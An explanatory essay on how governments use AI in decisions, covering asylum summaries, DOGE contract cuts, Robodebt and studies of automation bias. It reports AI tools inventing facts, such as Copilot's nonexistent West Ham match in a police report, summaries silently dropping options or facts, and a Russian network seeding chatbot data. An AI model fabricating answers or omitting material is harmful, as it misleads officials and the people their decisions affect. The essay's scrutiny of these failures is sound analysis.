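Officials can have a model read documents in several ways, such as pasting them into a chat window one at a time or running a whole archive through a script. In *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, Turobov and Coyle (2026) tried four methods on 63 United Nations documents and found no technical criterion for choosing between them. But the choice affects which evidence a government acts on, so Turobov and Coyle want officials to treat it as a decision about governance.

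In British asylum cases, AI summaries can influence decisions on individual claims. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a tool that condenses the transcript of an asylum interview, often 50 pages or more, into a short summary for the official who decides the claim. The summaries in the pilot gave no references to the transcript, so an official who doubted a line had to search the transcript to check it. In their campaign briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) point out that the tool writes new text rather than retrieving existing passages.

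Officials with summaries took an average of 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts. Checks on a sample of decisions found similar quality with and without the tool, and none of the officials interviewed thought a summary had influenced their decisions. But specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot did not test how those summaries would affect decisions.

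In April 2026 the Home Office extended an AI tool that summarises asylum interviews to its caseworkers. Specialists have since checked 203 summaries and failed 45 of them, according to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on freedom of information requests. A summary fails if it is factually inconsistent or does not help the reader get to know the case. The checkers also score whether it includes the most important facts, but a low score for this cannot make a summary fail.

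In the written answer *Asylum* (2026), Alex Norris, the minister at the time, called the tool an aid that officials cannot use to decide a claim. Ministers also say that caseworkers still read every document. Illingworth objects that officials saved the 23 minutes by spending less time on the transcript. They may have skipped parts, or a good summary may have helped them find their way around it faster, and the pilot's results don't show which. The claimant is the person most likely to notice a missing fact but never sees the summary.

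### Listing options

Suppose the evidence on vapes covers four options: a ban, a tax, plain packaging and a deposit that buyers get back when they return the device. An adviser asks a model for a two-page note, and the note includes only the first three. A minister who reads only the note cannot choose the deposit, however well she weighs the other options, unless she thinks of it herself or someone else mentions it. The omission is harder for her to catch than a false figure would be, because nothing in the note prompts her to check for it.

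Suppose a full analysis would score four options 4, 6, 5 and 8. If an AI summary leaves out the last one, the official who relies on it can choose nothing better than the option scored 6. The risk of losing a good option grows when one summary is based on another. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a given option, the option has a 73% chance of surviving three of them.

Advisers controlled ministers' options long before AI. Henry Kissinger joked in his memoirs about officials who offered a choice of nuclear war, present policy or surrender. But an adviser who drops an option normally knows they have done so, and the minister can ask why. If a model drops an option from a document that nobody else has read, the minister may have no one to ask. A model can also suggest ten more options in seconds, so a minister may end up with more choice than before.

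Some ministers already use chatbots in their work. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* cites an interview in which Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said he often used them for one or two hours a day. He gives the chatbot, usually Claude, his unstructured thoughts, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, and repeats this four or five times. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he had tried an AI tool on a pension bill and was astonished by what it offered, "even down to specific wording".

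Outsiders can find out little about such use. When AlgorithmWatch asked Wildberger's ministry for his prompts, it replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. In Britain, *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. He had asked which podcasts to appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government refused broader requests as "vexatious". *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026) reports a stricter rule in Irish departments, where civil servants may use some AI tools, but not to generate answers to members of parliament.

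### Drafting

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its staff how its version of Google's Gemini could write regulations. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the presenter told them Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said later that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he told colleagues. The department had already used AI on an aviation rule that it had not yet published.

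At the demonstration, the presenter typed in a topic and Gemini produced something that looked like a Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, the document in which an agency sets out a planned rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to be missing the text of the regulation.

Writing a rule is slow partly because the writer keeps finding problems, such as a definition that clashes with an older law or an exception that covers half the industry. Someone who checks a finished draft will probably find fewer of them. One employee took the plan to mean that staff would "proofread this machine product". The department also had fewer people to do the checking, because it had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers.

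Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought agencies should try these tools, but with a lot of scepticism. American agencies must be able to show that they reasoned their way to a rule, and a model can produce plausible reasons for a rule that nobody has thought through. But rules can take years to write, and delaying a safety rule can also lead to deaths.

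### Approval and execution

Near the end of the process, a model may return only a label and a short reason. In early 2025 Sahil Lavingia, an engineer with President Trump's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote a program to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and described it that June. The program sent a language model roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and the model labeled the contract "munchable" or not. The resulting list therefore included labels for longer contracts that the model had received only in part.

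The program valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth about $35,000. It marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", and the department had cancelled at least two dozen of those by the time of the report. Lavingia said staff were supposed to check the results. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told the reporters.

DOGE staff gave a model even less information at the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds museums and scholarship. Court filings described by the *New York Times* in March 2026 show that staff pasted short grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). They requested a yes or no, with a reason of under 120 characters. ChatGPT answered yes for a grant to fund a museum's heating and air conditioning. The endowment cancelled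 more than 1,400 grants, including most of those still active from the Biden years, so it might have cancelled many of them whatever ChatGPT answered.

When an AI agent also carries out the decision, officials may learn of a mistake only from the person it affects. Albania has given an AI system the title of minister for public procurement. In military planning, the time between approval and execution can be very short.

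### The West Midlands Police case

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa played the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no Maccabi fans in the ground. A safety advisory group, which includes the city council and the police, had decided on 16 October that Maccabi fans should get no tickets. The police wanted the ban mainly because of disorder in Amsterdam a year earlier, when Maccabi played Ajax.

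The group's chair had asked the police for a clearer rationale, and on 10 October a commander replied with a letter about Amsterdam. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by British MPs, found that some of the letter's claims came from an AI search. After heavy public criticism of the ban, the group agreed to meet on 24 October to reconsider it, and the police wrote a longer report for that meeting. This report listed a match against West Ham on 9 November 2023 as Maccabi's most recent in Britain.

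The match cited in the report never took place. West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that evening, which was easy to check. The false match came from a search with Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and senior officers approved the report with the error in it.

In late November the *Sunday Times* reported that Dutch police did not recognise parts of the account of Amsterdam. On 1 December MPs asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, about the West Ham match. He attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he told them it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI.

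Police inspectors were interviewing his staff at the same time, and a staff member told them that the match came from Copilot and was "an AI hallucination". Guildford wrote to the MPs on 12 January to correct his evidence. The MPs concluded that he had not meant to mislead them, because nobody had told him about Copilot, but that he had shown "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". They also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised, which may help explain why staff did not mention it sooner.

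The Home Secretary said on 14 January that she had lost confidence in Guildford (UnHerd, 2026), and he stepped down that month. In August the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The IOPC alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings.

The group decided on the ban eight days before the report of 24 October, according to the chief inspector of constabulary's *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). The invented match could therefore at most have helped to keep the ban in place. Yet the OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the ban to Copilot's errors, and the IOPC also describes the report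 as having "underpinned" the decision.

The AI-sourced claims in the letter of 10 October came early enough to affect the decision. Cooke found that the police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies in their oral briefing on 16 October, but noted that the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban.

People also made mistakes that did not involve Copilot. The report gave the number of Dutch officers deployed in Amsterdam as 5,000, a figure Guildford later called a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 when discussing a match in Paris. Cooke blamed confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. This bias may be why nobody checked a match that supported the force's case.

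### How often current models answer wrongly

In the West Ham case, the AI gave a wrong answer when "I don't know" would have done no harm. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models make this kind of mistake on a test of factual questions. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

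The 59% figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, not among all its answers. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, a 59% rate means that the other 30 produce about 18 wrong answers and 12 refusals. A 4% rate means about one wrong answer and 29 refusals. An official who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but may not be able to tell a wrong answer from a right one.

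A low rate does not guarantee fewer mistakes overall, because it does not account for how many questions a model answers correctly. Out of 100 questions, a model that answers 95 correctly and has a rate of 59% gives about three wrong answers, as does one that answers only 20 correctly and has a rate of 4%. A test of factual recall also does not measure how well a model summarises a document supplied by an official. The asylum checks are closer to that task.

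### When departments share a model

Governments often guard against mistakes by having two offices check the same case. Suppose each office gets 5% of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases, or 25 in 10,000. If both rely on the same AI model, they can make the same errors, and both can be wrong in up to 5% of cases, or 500 in 10,000. At that upper limit, the second check catches none of the first office's errors.

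For anything in between, if p is each office's error rate and r is the correlation between their errors:

share of cases where both are wrong = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p at 5% and r at 0.5, the result is about 2.6%, which is ten times the figure for independent errors.

Using models from two companies may help catch errors less than one would expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. AlgorithmWatch warns that officials may also appear to agree only because they asked chatbots similar questions. An official who reads the model's answer before forming a view is not an independent check either, because people tend to follow a machine's advice against other evidence, which is known as automation bias.

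Sharing a model has advantages too. When someone finds an error, the government can correct it everywhere at once, which is hard to do with thousands of caseworkers. People can also be inconsistent. The two groups of experts in the water review agreed only 55% of the time.

### Political slant and outside influence

Some errors have a political slant. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge how 24 models answered 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats tended to see the answers as leaning left, though less so when the researchers told the models to be neutral. Perceived slant does not prove inaccuracy, because on some questions the evidence favours one side.

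A model's slant can also change with the user. AlgorithmWatch asked models which policy the evidence "most strongly supports" and varied the German politician who would receive the answer. In one example, swapping a centre-left politician for a centre-right one reversed the conclusion. This did not happen every time, but when it does, a minister may receive her own opinion presented as evidence, and an official in another party's ministry may receive the opposite conclusion.

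Outsiders also try to influence what models produce. A pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda publishes millions of articles a year. Few people read them, and many researchers think the network aims to get the articles into chatbots' training data and search results. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 and found that they repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Alyukov and colleagues (2025, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*) tested four chatbots and found false claims in only 5% of answers. They thought the chatbots mostly cited Pravda sites on subjects that better sources had not covered.

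Much of the gap probably comes from the questions, since NewsGuard built its prompts around claims the network was already spreading. Both tests are now old. But if Alyukov and colleagues are right, officials should be most careful with obscure subjects, such as a minor foreign politician or a small border town.

### The American rules on "unbiased" AI

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", includes accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. In December the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put the principles into their contracts. It asked suppliers for fairly ordinary things, such as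 documentation about the model and a way for users to report bad answers.

Critics object that such rules let a government introduce political slant while claiming to remove it. The order gives DEI as its example of an ideological dogma and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts involved, but gives no example from the right. A supplier that wants federal contracts therefore has a reason to tilt its model's answers towards the president's views, and the slant may spread well beyond government if the supplier sells much the same model to the public. A later president could also keep the clause but replace the listed concepts with others.

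Defenders can reply that the government is only choosing tools for its own staff, and that without a rule officials would get whatever slant the company had built in. The order also lets suppliers comply partly by disclosing the instructions they give their models. These points support a rule about slant, but they don't justify one whose examples all come from one political side. An agency could instead ask a model the same questions with the parties' names swapped, as AlgorithmWatch did in Germany, and publish how often the answers changed.

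## Why officials follow machine advice, and when they do not

A wrong answer from an AI system usually does harm only when an official accepts it. Suppose a system recommends stopping a woman's benefits because she has undeclared earnings, but a letter in her file shows that the earnings belong to someone else with the same name. If the benefits officer stops the payments anyway, the mistake is an example of *automation bias*. If the earnings really are hers and the officer ignores the recommendation out of distrust of computers, the mistake is *algorithm aversion*. *Selective adherence* means following the advice only when it confirms what one already believes, as when an officer accepts such recommendations about claimants with foreign surnames but doubts them about everyone else.

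People often defer to a machine because they think it knows better than they do or because they want to save effort. Either reason can be sensible. If a system is wrong once in 10 cases and a proper check takes 10 minutes, an official who checks every case spends, on average, 100 minutes for each error she finds. If it is wrong once in 100 cases, she spends nearly 17 hours. A more accurate system therefore gives her less reason to check, and a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016) found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. People often stop trusting a machine after they see it make a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that this happened even when an algorithm did better than humans overall.

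### Risk scores and stereotypes

Some American courts use risk scores to help decide which defendants to release before trial. Green and Chen (2019) gave members of the public details of arrests and asked them to predict who would reoffend, with or without a score. Participants followed the score more closely when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

Judges in Kentucky showed a similar pattern in real cases. In 2011 the state made risk scores compulsory before trial. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of court records found that judges released more defendants at first, but the increase had almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to override a low score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one.

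These studies compared people who had a score with people who had no advice, so they can't show whether a human expert's score would have had the same effect. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) compared algorithmic with human advice in the Netherlands. It asked 605 members of the public to act as a school board and choose which of three new teachers to let go. Each teacher had a short written assessment and a score for future performance. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores and half that consultants had, and both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to choose which to believe.

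Only 11.5% of participants let the lowest-scoring teacher go when the score came from an algorithm, and 11.9% did when it came from consultants. About four in five followed the written assessment. The participants clearly did not defer to the algorithm, but the task had no correct answer, so the result doesn't show that they chose well. If the scores were 95% accurate, ignoring them may have been a worse mistake than following them.

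In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname for some of the 904 participants. Those participants were more likely to follow the score against her than against a teacher with a Dutch surname, whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, they found neither selective adherence nor automation bias.

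The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which the tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a risk factor. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The officials may also have guessed what the survey was about and given the respectable answer, a common reason such surveys fail to detect discrimination. The Kentucky records do not have this weakness, although the defendants may have differed in other ways.

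### Soldiers and civilians

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

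*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. When the AI's advice was wrong, the predicted chance of switching to the wrong answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

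West Point teaches its cadets to work with AI, which may explain the result, but the study can't prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people started using chatbots between those years. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice rounds against 52% for the civilians, so they may have had good reason to trust their own judgment. The adjustment for skill should remove some of that difference.

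Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is probably much too high. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, which gives about 524 easy rounds with an AI adviser. The paper counts 516, so it seems to have included nearly all of them. If so, a cadet who gave the right answer, heard the AI agree and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

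Algorithm aversion can be as dangerous as automation bias. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues note that the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Few experiments have tested officials who use language models, and the OECD's *Future directions for BPA* calls for more research on how civil servants can use AI safely. The closest match so far is *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), which tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help the public apply for benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps, which help poor American households buy food. The questions were hard because the researchers based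 them on mistakes that government staff had made. Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone, and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance to set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

Caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the questions right, and those with a chatbot averaged 70%. But the chatbot users could hardly tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's actual accuracy and their estimate of it was 0.04. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and their rate of agreement changed little with its quality, so they followed some wrong suggestions and ignored some right ones. On hard questions, even caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored only 65%.

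The table covers 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. The last column gives the accuracy the chatbot would need to do more good than harm. If N is the caseworkers' score with no suggestion, C their score with a correct one and W their score with a wrong one:

break-even accuracy = (N − W) ÷ (C − W)

| Questions | No suggestion (N) | Correct suggestion (C) | Wrong suggestion (W) | Break-even accuracy |
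|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

Almost any chatbot helps caseworkers with hard questions, because they often get those wrong on their own. On easy questions, a chatbot has to be right about 80% of the time to help at all, though this figure is rough because the table includes only four easy questions. A real chatbot that the company Nava built for such caseworkers answered 85% of the study's questions correctly. If it was no more accurate on easy questions than on the rest, it would have helped a lot with the hard questions and very little with the easy ones.

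These caseworkers advise applicants on many schemes. The government staff who decide claims know fewer schemes in more depth, so they would find more of the questions easy. They would probably gain less from correct suggestions and lose more from wrong ones.

### The effort of correcting a machine

People also object less when objecting takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to supply the right one. The second group corrected fewer figures and accepted more errors.

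The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence of automation bias. The experiment does show that bias, but the people with the extra step also left more of the correct figures unchanged. They were 68% accurate overall, against 66% for the others, so the extra step did not make them less accurate.

Whether a government should worry that extra paperwork discourages officials from overruling a machine depends on which mistakes matter most. Suppose a benefits system is right in 95 of 100 cases. If objecting is easy, officials might overturn 10 correct decisions and miss one of the five wrong ones, making 11 mistakes in total. If they have to write a page of reasons for each objection, they might overturn four correct decisions and miss three wrong ones, making seven. The agency makes fewer mistakes overall, but three claimants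 are left with the machine's error instead of one. The agency could also require reasons for agreeing with the machine, so that neither answer is less work, but every case would then take longer.

Beck and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. A small bonus for the best performers made no clear difference.

### Do experiments overstate the problem?

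Many of these experiments gave people an unfamiliar task with nothing at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not report it tested experts on the kind of work they did in their jobs. Three of the nine did too, but their evidence was much weaker. Most of the other six used online workers, who often earn more by finishing quickly, or gave experts a task unrelated to their jobs.

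Experiments may therefore exaggerate how readily officials defer to machine advice. The results for West Point cadets and Dutch civil servants are consistent with this. The Los Angeles caseworkers fit less well, because they had four years' experience on average and still did badly on easy questions when the suggestion was wrong. But they too were answering a survey, and more than a third of them failed an attention check.

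Other researchers reply that officials in real offices face pressures that experiments leave out, above all a heavy caseload. An official with 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, with no breaks. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people were especially likely to skip checks under heavy mental load. Ziadeh and Knoche add that overloaded people sometimes stop using the tool altogether, so a heavy caseload can also lead to aversion.

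Fear of blame may also make officials defer. An official who overrides a fraud warning about a man who turns out to be a fraudster may have to explain her decision to her manager. If she follows a false warning, she can say that the system recommended it. Psychologists have also found that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, and accepting a recommendation can feel like doing nothing.

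But blame can make people more careful if it falls on all errors equally. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people who had to answer for their accuracy made fewer errors from relying on automation than others did. When an agency investigates only the overrides that go wrong, its staff have a reason to agree with the machine. The agency can give them a reason to check the machine's advice by also investigating a sample of the cases in which they agreed.

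There is little direct evidence on how caseload and blame affect officials who use AI. The studies of experts probably show what trained officials can do when they have time, which many offices don't give them.

### What human review can and cannot catch

Reviewers find some kinds of error much more easily than others. The participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Officials who know the rules of their own scheme should do better, but they can still miss simple errors. Senior officers in the West Midlands approved a report that cited a football match that never took place.

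Suppose the official with 200 cases a day uses a system that gets 10 of them wrong, five through simple slips and five through misapplied rules. If she caught errors at the same rates as Beck's participants, she would find between five and six of the 10 by checking every case:

5 × 0.82 + 5 × 0.31 = 5.65

If a proper check takes 12 minutes, she has time for only 40 cases. If she picks them at random, she finds about one error a day and the other nine take effect. She could do better by choosing the cases with the largest sums or the most serious consequences, if the agency lets her choose.

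Officials can't catch some errors by reviewing individual cases. An official who reads only a summary can't see what it leaves out. She also can't tell from one file that the system rejects twice as many applicants from one district as from another, because each rejection may look reasonable by itself. She would need statistics on thousands of cases to find that pattern.

Agencies can make review work better. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more appropriately when they form their own view before seeing its recommendation. Gosciak and colleagues suggest showing the exact wording of the relevant rule next to the chatbot's answer, though this helps only if caseworkers have time to read it. They are wary of general warnings about AI errors, which have little evidence behind them and may also make people distrust correct advice. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems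 to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that many causes of this bias lie with the organisation using the system.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight most of these policies expect of them. In his view, such rules can make a flawed system seem legitimate. An agency can defend a doubtful tool by saying that a person makes the final decision, then blame that person when something goes wrong. Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned form of review works. He would then give the public a chance to examine and approve the plan.

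Green's claim that people cannot do the job seems too strong, since reviewers in these experiments caught many errors, but his proposal does not depend on it. An agency that doesn't know how many errors its reviewers catch has little basis for calling them a safeguard. It could find out fairly easily by adding 50 invented cases with known errors to a month's work, making sure that no real claimant is affected. If staff catch only 15, the agency should give them more time or stop using the system for those decisions.

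## When software replaces the judgement of front-line officials

Measuring how many errors officials catch helps only where officials still look at cases. In many large agencies they no longer do, and the software's decision takes effect unless the citizen objects. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced this change in two Dutch services, student grants and speeding fines. In their account, discretion moved from the people who met the public to the people who designed the systems.

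### Who decides at each stage

In a *street-level bureaucracy*, officials deal with citizens directly and decide their cases. Dutch grant officers once judged whether each student was gifted enough and poor enough, and they knew many of the students. They could estimate a shopkeeper's income when he kept poor accounts, but they could also give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car might decide that the student could pay for his own education.

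In a *screen-level bureaucracy*, officials work through a computer. The student grants office got its first machines in the mid-1960s, mainly to store records and print letters. Each automated step needed standard information from the step before, so the forms and rules became stricter. By the early 1980s, officers mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a 1986 law spelled out the assessment in detail, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. Officials considered a student's circumstances only if the student objected.

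In a *system-level bureaucracy*, officials no longer even type in the data. Students enter their own details, and the remaining staff maintain the system, answer questions and handle objections. Speeding fines were moving towards the same model. A police officer could once let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign was missing. Under the system introduced in 1990, a camera photographs the number plate, a computer sends a fixed fine, and the law no longer allows the reduction.

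| Stage | What officials do with an ordinary case | Who holds most of the discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Street-level | Judge the circumstances and decide | The caseworker, within limits set by superiors and courts |
| Screen-level | Enter data, and accept or reject the computer's answer | The caseworker in part, but increasingly the designers of the forms and decision trees |
| System-level | Nothing, unless the citizen objects | The system designers, lawyers and IT experts who turn the law into code |

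The designers of such software have to decide what a vague term means and which records count. The designers of the Dutch grant system, for instance, coded one reading of the travel expense rules, which an administrative court later rejected. A designer who misreads a rule can get everyone's case wrong, not just the cases one caseworker handles. Courts and superiors had spent a century learning to check caseworkers, and Bovens and Zouridis asked who checks the designers.

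They limited their account to agencies that process thousands of cases under "if this, then that" rules, and left open whether the same would happen in teaching, nursing or policing.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australian welfare recipients report their income every fortnight, and the law sets each payment by what they earned in that fortnight. For years the Department of Human Services compared those reports with employers' figures from the tax office. Each year, compliance officers then reviewed the roughly 20,000 most suspicious files, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer.

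Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015, reversed the burden of proof. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, described the process in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Recipients had to go online and explain any mismatch. If they didn't reply, or agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. It then recalculated the benefit on that income and sent them a demand for the difference.

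Take a person who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing for the next 13 while on benefits. The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year:

averaged income = A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

Suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. This person had no income while on benefits, so A$500 was correct. On the averaged income it would be far less:

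A$500 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$50

supposed debt = 13 × (A$500 − A$50) = A$5,850

With the scheme's 10% penalty the demand comes to A$6,435, and the person owes nothing.

Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme, got a debt this way. She had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit for the other six. Averaging is accurate only for people with a steady income. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed the government's data for the commission and summarised the results in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Among recipients who had any income, the share whose income was stable over the year ranged from under 3% on youth payments to between 5% and 10% on parenting payments.

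Recipients could correct the figures, but the department asked for details going back up to five years, though its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. It left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters to push people online. Many letters went to old addresses. In the pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have expected averaging to decide most cases. By late January 2017 averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

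### The warnings

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the legislation. In February 2015 officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later said no new law was necessary and did not mention averaging. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

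From September 2016 the system sent out 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had once reviewed in a year. By Christmas, newspapers were reporting many plainly wrong debts, and one report concerned a young man's suicide. The national council of welfare charities wrote to the minister explaining what was wrong with averaging. The commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point, but ministers defended it.

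The bodies that might have stopped the scheme did not. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April 2017 that the debts were accurate on the available information, and ministers quoted him for years afterwards. Members of the appeals tribunal ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt. The department recalculated the debt in each of those cases but kept using averaging for everyone else. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018 an outside law firm's draft advice said averaging was not permissible, and officials never had it finalised. The Solicitor-General gave similar advice in September 2019, and the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone that November.

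### What Robodebt cost

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for the royal commission, put the number of people with unlawful debts at about 433,000. The commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and found dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of legal basis. It also heard evidence that there was very little welfare fraud. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission considered the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm.

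The victims are still waiting for some of their compensation. In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a settlement of A$548.5 million, on top of an earlier A$112 million (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of the new settlement, an average of A$3,800 each. The deadline for payment is the end of 2026 (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

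SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the two settlements and the written-off debts, so most of it seems to be money the state had no right to collect. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), written before the second settlement, puts the cost at A$565 million. The scheme was meant to save money, but it lost money on either figure.

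### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authorities wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Parents who received childcare benefits had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If a family received €12,000 in benefits and could prove only €800 of a required €1,000 contribution, officials could demand the whole €12,000 back. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

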